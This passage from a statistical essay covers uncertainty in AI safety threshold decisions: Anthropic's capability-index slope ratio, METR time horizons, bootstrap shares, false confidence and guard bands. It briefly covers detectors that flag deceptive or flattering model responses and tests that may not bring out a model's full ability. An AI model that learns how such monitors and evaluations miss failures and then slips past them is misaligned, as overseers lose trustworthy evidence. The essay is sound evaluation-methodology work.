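The human line is an estimated threshold, and METR suspects that its testers had too little incentive to finish the long tasks. The author therefore tried a stronger hypothetical baseline, in which humans succeed at 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%. This lowered the crossing for Opus 4.5 to 35.9 minutes, slightly below the 39.4 minutes of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Under the original baseline, Opus 4.5 was far ahead.

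A more stable comparison would fix a task length, say eight hours, and subtract the model's success rate from the humans'. That difference always lies between −1 and 1. Since the humans and the models attempted the same tasks, each bootstrap draw should use the same task families for both. The human attempts also determine each task's assigned length, so a full bootstrap would resample those attempts and recompute the lengths.

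### Anthropic's slope ratio

Under Anthropic's safety policy, a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI automation dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published on 7 April, introduced a statistical measure of acceleration. The company divides the recent slope of a capability index by the earlier slope and compares the result with the twofold threshold.

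Anthropic's index is a version of Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses item response theory, which gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale, fitted so that a model's expected score is higher the further its ability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty. Models don't all need to have taken the same benchmarks. Anthropic's fit uses about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. Few of those benchmarks are difficult for Mythos Preview, which makes its index score less certain.

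Anthropic uses only its own models for the trend, keeping the best-scoring configuration of each and dropping any model that didn't advance the frontier. This leaves just eight points up to Claude Opus 4.6, plus Mythos Preview. Anthropic argues that the earlier trend was steady enough for a meaningful departure to be visible. It fitted a two-piece line three times, each time placing the breakpoint at a different one of the three models before Mythos Preview.

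The ratio of the later slope to the earlier one was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the breakpoint. With the break at Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4. The margin, which is twice the earlier slope minus the later one, is about +2 points a year in the first fit and −36 in the second, so which side of the threshold the estimate is on depends on the breakpoint.

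This spread comes from the later slope, since the denominator is nearly the same in both fits. With the break at Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview is the only later model, and the two models' public dates are two months apart. If the fit uses those dates, a one-point error in Mythos Preview's score changes the later slope by about 6 points a year and the ratio by about 0.4.

Anthropic drew error bars on the scores by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. As the previous section explained, this makes the bars about half as long as they should be if benchmarks are independent, and too short by even more if related benchmarks rise and fall together. The bars also show uncertainty in individual scores, not in the ratio. The range from 1.86 to 4.3 comes from three fits to one set of scores, so it is not a confidence interval for the ratio.

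Anthropic also ran ablations, removing families of benchmarks and groups of models to see whether the ratio held up. It describes the ratio as relatively stable, but writes in its conclusion that the size of the bend "varies significantly across dataset and methodological changes". Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks the greatest uncertainty, because a different reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

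In the other check, a walk-forward analysis, Anthropic refitted the index as of each earlier release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. This is a good test, because the newest model always has the fewest benchmarks hard enough for it. Anthropic gives no figures from the check. With only eight earlier frontier models, it could compare Mythos Preview with perhaps five or six past releases, so even a clear result would be modest evidence.

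### Why Anthropic judged the threshold not crossed

Anthropic uses the slope ratio to rule acceleration out. If the index shows no acceleration, the company can be fairly sure that AI isn't causing any. If it does show acceleration, someone has to find the cause, because the policy is concerned with AI speeding up its own development, and a jump caused by more staff or computing power would not count.

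Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that the bend did not reflect a doubling caused by AI:

- Interviews with the people involved attributed the identifiable gains to human research, done without significant help from the models available at the time.
- The slope measures progress up to Mythos Preview, so any help from AI came from earlier models.
- Staff in a survey reported being about four times as productive with the model as with no AI (a geometric mean), but research also needs computing power. Anthropic estimated that overall progress was less than twice as fast, and that doubling it would take roughly ten times the reported productivity gain.
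- When the company followed up early claims that the model had made major research contributions on its own, the contributions turned out to be smaller or different in kind.

Anthropic calls the interviews its most direct evidence but also the part it can least substantiate in public, though it gave external reviewers more detail. If the second reason is right and the slope can't show what Mythos Preview will contribute to later models, then a flat slope couldn't have cleared the model either.

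Anthropic gave the most weight to its own experience with the model. It had used the model extensively and didn't think it was close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to after three more months of work on its tools. Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. An exact slope ratio would probably not have changed that decision, because it could show whether progress had accelerated but not why.

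### A joint resampling of the slope ratio

A probability that the slope ratio is below 2 would require carrying the uncertainty through the whole calculation. In each replicate, the analyst:

1. draws benchmark families with replacement, using the same draw for every model;
2. refits the index for all 300 or so models;
3. selects each model's best configuration again, and then the frontier models;
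4. fits the two-piece line at each breakpoint;
5. stores twice the earlier slope minus the later slope.

The share of positive values is the share of replicates below the threshold. The analyst should choose the breakpoint in advance or report the share for each candidate breakpoint. If the data determine the breakpoint, the analyst should choose it again in each replicate.

The published error bars can't replace this procedure, because they don't show how errors in different models' scores are related. Some shared errors cancel. For example, according to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistical consultant's blog post, the April card set the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 on the index, a mistake that Anthropic later corrected. Moving the whole scale up or down changes neither slope, and stretching it multiplies both by the same factor, so such an error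 leaves their ratio unchanged. An error in the score at the breakpoint can instead push the slopes apart and change the ratio. Joint resampling accounts for both effects.

Anthropic could get a rough answer from its existing 100 refits by computing the margin in each one and doubling that margin's distance from the full estimate, though a new bootstrap with more replicates would be better. Either method would cover only the uncertainty from the choice of benchmarks. Models also scatter around any trend, because some releases are unusually good and some come out early or late. Anthropic could estimate the usual scatter from the earlier models and add it to the error in Mythos Preview's score. Resampling the models wouldn't measure this scatter well, because Mythos Preview is the only model after the breakpoint, so each replicate either contains it or has nothing to fit the later slope to.

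### The index in later system cards

Nine days after the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and reported how far both models were from the earlier trend line. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above the line, or about five months of progress at the earlier rate of 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above it, within the error bars.

This distance is a difference, so calculating it doesn't require dividing by a two-month interval. The July card gives a 95% interval of 157.3 to 165.4 for Mythos 5, a later model in the same class, which corresponds to a standard error of about 4 points after the subsampling correction. If Mythos Preview's standard error was similar, its score was about 1.4 standard errors above the line, before allowing for error in the line or for any errors the score and the line share. This is some, but not strong, evidence of a jump.

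In the July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that Opus 5 was the first Opus model above the trend, after Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 were both on it. Opus 5 scored 162.1, with an interval of 158.0 to 167.3, which would be about 154 to 172 if corrected for subsampling. This was the highest point estimate yet, but Anthropic called it statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5's 161.3 and treated Opus 5 as a non-frontier model, so the slope ratios did not change. Including Opus 5 would probably have lowered them, because it came out more than three months after Mythos Preview and the frontier had barely moved.

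Anthropic saw no sign of further acceleration, though it said the picture was "not conclusive". Three models above the line are weaker confirmation than three independent scores would be, because their scores come from one fit and share many of the same benchmarks. If those benchmarks favour Anthropic's recent models, all three scores are too high.

Anthropic again judged that the model did not cross the threshold. It based this mostly on its experience that the model was not close to replacing its researchers. It also cited the index and its internal measures, only partly published, of how much AI speeds up its research.

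### Cut-offs fitted to labelled examples

A detector's cut-off directly affects the safety metric because it determines which responses count as failures. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model that estimates the probability that a response shows a fault such as flattery or deception. They measured its performance by F1, which combines the share of flagged responses that are real failures with the share of real failures that are flagged. A perfect detector has an F1 of 1.

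With a cut-off of 0.5, the median F1 across benchmarks was 0.706. Fitting the cut-off to ten labelled examples raised it to 0.793. But the gain came from benchmarks with unvalidated labels, mostly from four where Jev ranked responses well but gave low probabilities. On benchmarks with validated labels, fitting lowered F1 by 0.025, because the noise in the fitted cut-off outweighed the benefit of fitting it.

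With only ten labels, some bootstrap replicates may contain no failures. This happens in about 3% of replicates if three of the ten labels are failures, and in about 35% if only one is. The analyst has no basis for setting a cut-off in those replicates, but can't simply drop them.

With more labels, the analyst can bootstrap the cut-off itself. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *ExpSeek* for an AI agent that browses the web and receives advice when it seems uncertain. They measured the agent's uncertainty at each step and fitted a logistic curve to predict whether the step was wrong. The cut-off is the uncertainty at which the predicted probability of an error is 50%. It equals −b/w, where b is the curve's intercept and w is its slope. Because the cut-off is a ratio, it becomes unstable when uncertainty predicts errors poorly and w is close to zero.

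For the smaller of Zhang and colleagues' two agents, the 95% interval for the cut-off was 0.225 to 0.257 on final answers, but 0.314 to 0.413 on intermediate steps, where uncertainty was a weaker guide to errors. They use the whole interval instead of one value, giving no advice when the agent's uncertainty is below it, always giving advice when it is above, and raising the probability of advice steadily in between. Their intervals may be too narrow, since they resampled individual steps, and steps from the same attempt are probably correlated.

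If a failure rate depends on an estimated cut-off, the analyst should refit the cut-off in every bootstrap replicate before counting failures. eval-toolkit's *Bootstrap*, part of a software library's documentation, describes how to do this when the cut-off is fitted on data separate from the test set. Each replicate resamples the labelled examples, refits the cut-off, and applies it to a resampled test set. The library's developer reports intervals 1.5 to 2 times as wide as with a fixed cut-off, but gives no data to support the figure. Refitting in each replicate is necessary only if users will refit the cut-off on new data. Once a detector's developer has permanently fixed the cut-off, its value is known, so the analyst only needs to estimate how often the detector is wrong at that value.

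## What the share of replicates below the threshold means

"The probability of being below the threshold" can refer to three quantities: the share of replicates below the threshold, a Bayesian posterior probability, and the chance that a decision rule gives the right answer. For the invented system, the share is 94.5%, but the other two can be very different from that.

### Three probabilities

The analyst can compute the share of replicates from the dataset and the threshold alone. A Bayesian posterior probability is the probability that the true value is below the threshold, given the data and a prior, which is a distribution describing which true values were plausible before the test. Suppose the developer has tested many similar systems, whose true values average 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Combining this prior with the new estimate of 0.42 gives a posterior centred on 0.485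 with a standard deviation of 0.035. The probability that the system's true value is below the threshold of 0.50 is then about 66%, so about a third of such systems with an estimate of 0.42 would have true values above the threshold.

The chance that a decision rule gives the right answer depends on the true value. Suppose an analyst declares a system below the threshold whenever its estimate is below 0.50. The analyst will be wrong in about 34% of tests if the true value is 0.52, and in about 2% if it is 0.60. The analyst can calculate these error rates before the test, but can't tell which one applies because the true value is unknown.

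The share and the posterior probability agree if there is a single threshold, the errors are symmetric with the same spread at every true value, and the prior is flat (every true value is treated as equally plausible). The bootstrap gives a normal curve centred on the estimate of 0.42. With a flat prior, the posterior is the same curve, because the estimate is as likely to be 0.08 too low as 0.08 too high, so the true value is as likely to be 0.08 above the estimate as 0.08 below it. Martin (2019), in *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference*, points out that this curve is also a confidence distribution, which is a distribution computed from the data so that its 95% intervals contain the true value in 95% of repetitions, and likewise for any other percentage.

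Analysts often choose a flat prior for convenience rather than because they believe it. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (Liu, Williams and Hannig, 2025) describes this as common in psychology and shows that the results can mislead when the prior doesn't match how the true values arise. A developer whose last three models came out above the limit has reason to expect the next model to be above it too, and shouldn't report 94.5% as the probability that the next model is safe.

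### How noisy the share is

If the true value is exactly on the threshold, the share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The estimate lands Z standard errors below the threshold, where Z follows the standard normal distribution. The share is then Φ(Z), where Φ gives the proportion of that distribution below a given value, and Φ(Z) is uniformly distributed. A system on the threshold therefore gets a share of 80% or more in one test out of five, and 95% or more in one out of twenty. *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?* (Martin, 2024) proves the same for any straight boundary when the errors are normal.

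The invented system's share would also change a lot if someone repeated the evaluation. If the true value were 0.42, the share would be between 48% and 99.9% in 90% of repetitions. As before, extra replicates can't narrow this range.

In this simple case, one minus the share is a p-value, the probability of getting an estimate at least this far below the threshold if the true value were exactly at the threshold. For the invented system, the p-value is 5.5%. The probability that the system is above the threshold is a different quantity, and it was about 34% with the prior based on similar systems.

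### Bias and skew

If an estimator tends to come out too low, its bootstrap replicates tend to be even lower than the estimate, because the analyst computes them in the same way. If the true value is on the threshold and the downward bias is b standard errors, the share of replicates below the threshold is Φ(Z + 2b) instead of Φ(Z).

The bias-corrected method, or BC, looks for this problem by counting the replicates below the original estimate. Without bias, about half would be. The analyst converts the actual fraction into standard errors, as z₀ = Φ⁻¹(fraction), and subtracts it twice:

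corrected share = Φ(Φ⁻¹(share) − 2z₀).

If 60% of the invented system's replicates were below 0.42, z₀ would be 0.25, and the corrected share would be 86% instead of 94.5%.

BC works only for small biases. The score in Messenger's tests that was above its own 95% interval would have a z₀ of at least 1.96, so the correction would move the result by almost four standard errors.

The standard error may also change with the true value. Suppose a model fails on 2 of 100 independent queries, and the limit is 1 in 20, as in xAI's former framework. If replicates exactly at the limit count as half, the share below it is 96.7%. But the standard error of the failure rate is 1.4 percentage points if the true rate is 2%, and 2.2 points if it is 5%. The replicates have the smaller spread, so they understate the risk of a false clearance, which depends on the larger one. If the true rate were 5%, 7.8% of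 tests would give a result at least this good, counting those with exactly 2 failures as half, so the share should be about 92%.

Efron's BCa method ("bias-corrected and accelerated") adds a correction for this. The acceleration a measures how quickly the standard error grows as the true value rises. To estimate it, the analyst leaves out one unit at a time and measures how skewed the resulting changes are. With w = Φ⁻¹(share) − z₀, the formula is

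corrected share = Φ(w / (1 + aw) − z₀).

In the example, where z₀ is 0.10 and a is 0.11, BCa gives 91%, which is close to the right answer. When a is zero, BCa reduces to BC.

### Curved boundaries

Some safety decisions depend on several metrics together. With two metrics, each system is a point on a plane, and a boundary separates the safe region from the dangerous one. If the boundary is straight, measurement error is equally likely to move a system on the boundary to either side. If the boundary curves around the dangerous region, error moves the system to the safe side more than half the time. This acts like a bias, and it again enters twice, once in the estimate and once in the replicates.

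Efron, Halloran and Holmes (1996) studied this problem in *Bootstrap confidence levels for phylogenetic trees*. Biologists resample DNA data, build a family tree from each replicate, and calculate the share of replicates in which a group of species appears together. The datasets that would produce the group make up a region with curved boundaries. To correct the share, the analyst finds a point on the boundary near the data, resamples from there, and counts how many of the new replicates land inside the region, which would be half if the boundary were straight.

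For example, if 90.3% of ordinary replicates and 61.8% of those drawn from the boundary are on the safe side, then z₀ is Φ⁻¹(0.618), or 0.3, and the BC formula lowers the 90.3% to 76%. In *The problem of regions*, Efron and Tibshirani (1998) extended the approach to other questions, such as how many peaks a distribution has, and examined how closely such figures match p-values and posterior probabilities.

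Shimodaira's multiscale bootstrap, from *An approximately unbiased test of phylogenetic tree selection* (2002), avoids having to find the boundary. The analyst draws replicates of several sizes. If σ² is the original sample size divided by the replicate's size, then approximately

σ Φ⁻¹(share) = v + cσ²,

where v is the estimate's distance from the boundary in standard errors and c reflects the curvature. Smaller replicates scatter more widely, so they reveal more of the curve. In the same example, replicates of half the original size would have a share of 87.1%. A straight boundary would have given 82.1%. Solving for the two unknowns gives v = 1.0 and c = 0.3. The corrected share is Φ(v − c), which is again 76%. In practice the analyst fits the line to more than two sizes. Both methods assume a smooth boundary and become less accurate near a corner, such as the point where a system is exactly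 on two limits.

### Parameters at the edge of their range

A failure rate can't be below zero, and neither can the variance between task families. Andrews (2000) showed in *Inconsistency of the bootstrap when a parameter is on the boundary of the parameter space* that the bootstrap can fail when a parameter's true value is at such a limit, however much data there is.

His example is a mean that can't be negative. The estimate is the sample average, or zero if the average is negative. When the true mean is zero, the estimate is zero in half of all datasets, so half of the replicates should be zero too. But the replicates scatter around the observed average. If that average is one standard error above zero, only 16% of them are zero, and if it is one standard error below, 84% are. More data make the standard error smaller, but the average is still as likely to be at least one standard error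 from zero.

One repair is to draw much smaller replicates. If each has a hundredth of the data, the replicates spread ten times as widely, so a distance of one original standard error is small relative to their spread, and 46% of them are zero. This doesn't help when a test finds no failures, which a later section covers.

### False confidence in satellite tracking

Worse data can also make a danger look less likely, an effect called probability dilution. Satellite operators estimate how close two objects will come and calculate the probability that they will collide. Suppose the best estimate is a direct hit. If the standard error of the relative position in each direction is a third of the objects' combined radius, the usual calculation gives a collision probability of 99%. If it is equal to the radius, the probability is 39%, and if it is ten times the radius, 0.5%. As the standard error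 grows, the probability spreads over a larger area, so less of it falls within the circle where a collision would occur.

Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem*, showed that dilution is a special case of a wider problem. Their theorem covers any method that turns data into a probability distribution over the true value with a bounded density. For any true value, and any probability and share of datasets below 100%, there is a false claim to which the method will give at least that probability in at least that share of datasets.

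The proof uses a very narrow interval around the true value. If the interval is 0.002 wide, a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.05 has at most 1.6% of its area inside it. Whatever the estimate is, the curve therefore assigns at least 98.4% probability to the false claim that the true value is outside the interval.

Nobody bases a safety decision on such a claim. Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, looked for cases of false confidence that would matter in practice and found the worst ones in non-linear combinations of several unknowns. One was the ratio of two means, 0.1 and 0.01, each estimated from 100 measurements with a standard deviation of 1. The true ratio was 10, but in more than 80% of datasets the posterior gave at least 95% probability to the false claim that the ratio was outside 6 to 14.

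A single limit doesn't prevent this if the metric is an unstable ratio. In Martin's 2019 paper, the true ratio of a standard deviation to a mean was 10, but the posterior probability of the false claim that the ratio was 9 or less was often close to 1. This is another reason to compare slopes by their difference, as in the previous section.

### Whether the problem affects AI thresholds

With a single threshold and a well-behaved metric, more noise moves the share towards 50%. If the invented system's standard error rose from 0.05 to 0.5, its share would fall from 94.5% to 56%. For a system with an estimate above the threshold, more noise would raise the share, but never past 50%, which few people would take as evidence of safety.

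Requiring a system to exceed several thresholds at once can dilute the calculated probability of danger. Suppose a developer reasons that a serious attack requires five abilities, and defines a system as dangerous only if it exceeds the thresholds for all five. If each estimate is exactly at its threshold and the errors are independent, the calculated probability of danger is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. The developer would then report that the system is 97% likely to be safe.

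Poor data can even make a system look safe when every estimate is above its limit. In this table, all the estimates are 0.08 above their limits:

| Standard error | One threshold: share on the safe side | Five thresholds: share on the safe side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 25% |
| 0.20 | 34% | 88% |
| 0.50 | 44% | 94% |
| Extremely large | 50% | 97% |

A developer who required 95% would clear this system if the tests were bad enough. Positive correlation between the errors weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of errors, five estimates at their limits would give a 17% probability of danger.

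According to Martin's 2024 paper, a system on the edge of the dangerous region will get high safe shares more often than the uniform result predicts if that region is convex and not bounded by a single straight boundary. A region is convex if a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The region above all five thresholds meets both conditions. Martin conjectures that every claim about a non-linear combination has at least a mild form of this problem.

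The opposite definition, under which a system is dangerous if it exceeds any one threshold, errs towards caution. If five estimates were exactly at their thresholds, only 3% of replicates would count as safe.

Under the first definition, the developer can avoid dilution by testing the thresholds separately. A system is safe if it is below any one of the five, so the developer could require a share of 99% on at least one. A system exactly at all five thresholds would then pass by luck in at most 5% of tests, even if the errors were correlated. *Space Oddity?* (Elkantassi and Davison, 2021) takes a similar approach to satellites. It finds that the usual estimate of the collision probability can be badly biased, but that inference about the distance can be highly accurate.

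### What the satellite operators do

A stricter remedy for satellites is to require that a confidence region for the relative position doesn't touch the collision circle. NASA's collision-risk team tested this in Hejduk, Snow and Newman's *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*. Operators usually move a satellite when the collision probability is at least 1 in 10,000. Two days before the closest approach, 48 of the diluted events in the team's records reached that probability, but a 95% confidence region would have required action for 364.

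The team accepts that a low probability from poor data doesn't show that a satellite is safe, and labels such cases "No Conclusion". It still recommends leaving the satellite where it is, because moving it has its own risks and operators already accept the danger from the roughly 95% of potentially destructive debris that they can't track. Whether an AI release should also go ahead after an inconclusive result depends on how bad each error would be, which the next section covers.

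### The Bayesian reply

Many Bayesians don't see a paradox. Commenters on *the false confidence theorem and bayesian reasoning*, a LessWrong post, argue that someone who knows nothing about two satellites should think a collision unlikely, because very few pairs collide. Similarly, people who don't know tomorrow's lottery numbers can still confidently predict that they will lose. On this view, predicting a rare event takes evidence, and noisy data provide too little of it.

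Martin agrees that someone who believes the prior has some protection. Averaged over the true values the prior describes, a claim with a prior probability of 1% will reach a posterior above 20% in at most 5% of datasets. But the same result is a problem for someone who chose a vague prior for convenience. Such a prior gives a collision a tiny probability only because the collision circle is small, so the posterior will rarely become large even if the satellites are about to collide.

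So the dispute is mainly about whether the prior is realistic. It is roughly right for satellites, since most pairs miss each other, but a flat prior is much harder to defend for five AI capabilities. It treats the five true values as unrelated, which makes exceeding all the thresholds at once look improbable before any data are seen. But models that do well on one test of ability tend to do well on others, which is why a single index can summarise many benchmarks. Including that relationship in the prior would give a higher probability of danger.

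A prior based on earlier models has another weakness, because newer models are usually more capable. A developer with a well-supported prior should use and publish it. Without one, it is safer to limit the rate of false clearances at every true value, because this doesn't require knowing how the true values are distributed.

### A simulation check

Anyone who can run the analysis can also test it on simulated data. The analyst:

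1. sets the true value exactly on the threshold;
2. simulates a dataset with the same size and structure as the real one;
3. runs the whole bootstrap on it and records the share on the safe side;
4. repeats steps 2 and 3 at least 1,000 times and counts how often the share exceeds 95%.

The answer should be about 5%. With 1,000 simulated datasets, anything from about 3.6% to 6.4% is consistent with that.

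Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, ran a check of this kind on the satellite problem. They set the collision distance at 2.00 and the true distance at 1.99, so that the satellites would just collide, and simulated 100,000 datasets at each noise level. A confidence distribution for the distance gave more than 95% confidence in a miss in about 5% of datasets. The flat-prior calculation did so more often as the noise increased. It does so in every dataset once the standard error exceeds about 6.2, because even an estimated direct hit gives a collision probability below 5%. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025), a review of methods that avoid this problem, uses the term "false confidence rate" for how often a method gives high confidence to a false claim.

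For normal errors, the results of the check are easy to calculate:

| Analysis | How often the share exceeds 95% |
|---|---|
| One threshold, correct bootstrap | 5% |
| 80% subsamples without the correction | 21% |
| Ten runs per prompt, correlation 0.5, treated as independent | 24% |
| Estimate biased downward by half a standard error | 26% |
| Danger means exceeding five thresholds, and the system is on all five | 82% |

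For a fitted index, the analyst simulates the underlying results and refits the index each time. With METR's time horizon and a hypothetical limit of eight hours, this would mean setting h to 480 minutes, keeping the fitted slope β, and simulating a success or failure for every attempt. The simulation must include realistic differences between task families and between tasks. If it treats all attempts as independent, a bootstrap that makes the same mistake will look accurate. A thousand simulated datasets with a thousand replicates each require a million fits, which take about three hours at a hundredth of a second per fit.

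If the share exceeds 95% too often, the analyst should first look for a mistake, such as the wrong resampling unit. If there is none, they can raise the required share until only 5% of the simulated datasets exceed it. With a downward bias of half a standard error, the required share would be 99.6%. Liu and colleagues similarly adjust Bayesian regions so that they contain the true value at the stated rate, whatever that value is.

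With several thresholds, the analyst should repeat the check at different points on the boundary. If a system is on one limit and far above the other four, the share would exceed 95% in about 5% of tests. Checking only that point would miss the corner, where the system is on all five limits and the share would exceed 95% in 82% of tests.

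## Turning the probability into a decision

A decision rule uses the test data to determine whether to clear a system, meaning to declare it below the threshold. Here the threshold is exactly 0.50, and the invented system again has an estimate of 0.42 with a standard error of 0.05.

### Three rules for one result

Comparing only the estimate with the threshold clears every system whose estimate is below 0.50, including the invented system. If a system's true value is exactly 0.50, its estimate is as likely to be below the threshold as above it, so this rule clears it half the time. More data don't lower that rate, because they narrow the spread of estimates around 0.50 without moving its centre.

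A guarded rule requires the 95% upper confidence bound to be below the threshold. The invented system narrowly fails, since its bound is 0.502.

The third rule weighs the costs of the two errors. Suppose a false alarm costs 1 unit and a false clearance costs L units, and let p be the probability that the system is above the threshold. Clearing the system has an expected cost of Lp, and not clearing it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Clearing is at least as cheap when Lp ≤ 1 − p, or

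p ≤ 1/(1 + L).

For the invented system, p is about 5.5%, so under the rule a developer should clear it for any L up to about 17. That includes a developer who considers a false clearance 10 times as bad as a false alarm, but not one who considers a false clearance 20 times as bad.

The p in this formula is a posterior probability, and 5.5% is the posterior probability only if the prior is flat. With the previous section's prior based on similar systems, p was about 34%, so the developer should clear the system only if L is below about 2.

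Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples*, show that all three rules belong to one family. They study factory approvals, where higher means better. With the direction reversed, each rule clears a system if

estimate ≤ threshold − k × standard error.

The bare comparison has k = 0 and the guarded rule has k = 1.645. For the cost rule, k is the number of standard errors that leaves 1/(1 + L) of the normal distribution in the tail. The first two columns below come from Jiang and Yang, and the others apply them to the invented example.

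| Cost ratio L | k | Highest estimate that clears | Chance of clearing a system truly at 0.50 | Chance of clearing a system truly at 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 50% | 95% |
| 4 | 0.842 | 0.458 | 20% | 78% |
| 9 | 1.282 | 0.436 | 10% | 62% |
| 19 | 1.645 | 0.418 | 5% | 48% |
| 99 | 2.326 | 0.384 | 1% | 23% |

A developer who uses the bare comparison therefore acts as if both errors were equally bad, and one who requires a 95% bound acts as if a false clearance were 19 times as bad as the other error. The satellite operators in the previous section usually act at a collision probability of 1 in 10,000, as if a collision were about 10,000 times as bad as an unnecessary manoeuvre.

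Jiang and Yang suggest a ratio of at least 20 for safety-critical parts in cars, aircraft and medical devices, 5 to 10 for consumer products, and about 1 for cosmetic features. A ratio for an AI system is harder to choose, partly because the two errors affect different people. A false alarm mostly affects the developer, who may have to delay a release or add safeguards, while a false clearance may harm people outside the company. The developer's ratio may therefore be lower than the public's. People who can't agree on an exact ratio can ask whether a false clearance would be more than 17 times as bad as a false alarm, since 17 is the break-even ratio here.

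### Error rates and the data needed

The guarded rule clears a system if its estimate is 0.418 or lower. If the true value is 0.50, that cutoff is 1.645 standard errors below it, so the rule clears the system 5% of the time. The rate falls as the true value rises. At 0.52, the guarded rule clears the system about 2% of the time, while the bare comparison clears it 34% of the time.

The cost of this protection is a high rate of false alarms. A system truly at 0.42 clears only if its estimate is slightly below its true value, which happens about 48% of the time. More data would help. Let s be the new standard error. The highest estimate that clears is 0.50 − 1.645s, and for a 90% chance of clearing, this must be 1.282 standard errors above 0.42. The margin of 0.08 must therefore cover both distances:

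0.08 = (1.645 + 1.282) × s, so s = 0.0273.

The test therefore needs (0.05/0.0273)², or about 3.35, times as much data, which means about 325 independent pass-or-fail tasks instead of 97. A system whose true value is 0.46 has half the margin, so it needs four times as many tasks, about 1,300. The extra data must come from new resampling units, not more runs of the same prompts.

Failing the guarded rule is not evidence that a system is dangerous. The developer can apply the same distance on the other side of the threshold, declaring a system above it only if the estimate is above 0.582, and treat anything between 0.418 and 0.582 as inconclusive. The usual response to an inconclusive result is more testing.

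If the decision can't wait, the developer can still choose the option with the lower expected loss. With L = 20, the expected loss is 1.10 for clearing the invented system and 0.95 for not clearing it, so the developer should hold it back. A perfect test would remove the risk of both errors, so further testing could reduce the expected loss by at most 0.95. In a case this close, that is almost as much as the loss from a false alarm.

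### Guard bands in measurement standards

Inspectors face the same problem when, for example, they check whether waste water contains too much mercury. The standard guide to this problem is JCGM 106, by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, whose members include the main international standards bodies. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012) reproduces the guide for the authorities that regulate measuring instruments.

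The guide distinguishes between a tolerance limit, which applies to the true value, and an acceptance limit, which applies to the measured value. The distance between them is the guard band. Under the guarded rule, the invented example has a tolerance limit of 0.50 and an acceptance limit of 0.418, so its guard band is 0.082.

Acceptance limits can balance two risks (ISO/IEC, 2012). The consumer's risk is that an inspector accepts an item that doesn't conform, and the producer's risk is that an inspector rejects one that does. These correspond to false clearances and false alarms.

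The guide also considers how the items' true values vary, which can greatly change the consumer's risk. If a developer's systems followed the previous section's prior, the guarded rule would clear about 3% of them, and about a fifth of those would be above the threshold. The 5% error rate would still be correct, because it is the chance of clearing a system exactly on the threshold, not the share of cleared systems that are above it.

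The OIML guide assumes that the inspector has already corrected for all recognised significant systematic effects. A guard band based on the standard error doesn't replace those corrections. For example, if a grader is known to miss a tenth of failures, the evaluator should correct the failure rate before adding the guard band.

The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, also requires signatories to include a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must suit the risk and allow for uncertainty about the sources of risk, the assessment and the safeguards. Besides sampling error, this includes later improvements in capability and tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability. But the code specifies neither the size of the margin nor an acceptable rate of false clearances, so two companies could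 use very different guard bands and both claim to comply.

### A guard band for a navigation model

In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) applied JCGM 106 to AI models that use a smartphone's magnetic sensor to locate someone in a mine. They trained the models on 95 location classes, each defined by a place and usually a walking direction, and tested them 34 months later, when only 42 of the classes were still accessible.

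One danger is that a model directs people to places they can't reach. A model that guessed at random would name one of the 53 missing classes in 55.8% of its predictions. Platte and colleagues set the acceptance limit at half of this, 27.9%, and required 95% of repeated trainings to fall below it. They trained the main candidate 299 times, and it passed with a 95th percentile of 19.8%.

This guard band is generous, but Platte and colleagues chose one half by convention instead of calculating a distance from the standard error. The limit therefore has no stated rate of false clearances, and a test with much more or much less noise would have had the same guard band.

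Their other criterion, for precision, has no guard band. It required the 5th percentile of precision across repeated trainings to exceed 5 or 10 times the chance level. To add a guard, a developer could require every run to pass. Each run has a 95% chance of being above the true 5th percentile, so all n runs are above it with probability 0.95^n. This probability first drops below 5% at n = 59, so the developer would need at least 59 runs to use their minimum as a 95% lower bound on the 5th percentile. For this system, 59 trainings would take 22 hours of GPU time.

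Using a low percentile instead of the mean mattered in one configuration, where 34 of 77 training runs collapsed and each produced a model that always named the same class. The mean was still far above chance and easily passed its test, but the 5th percentile was far below chance. A developer deploys the model from only one run, so relying on the mean would have meant missing a 44% risk of deploying a useless model.

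Repeated trainings don't capture all the uncertainty. When Platte and colleagues resampled the 42 classes, the candidate's precision had a 95% interval of 0.33 to 0.48, several times wider than the spread between trainings. The whole interval is above the stricter limit of 0.238, so the candidate would have passed with this uncertainty included.

### Guard bands in manufacturing

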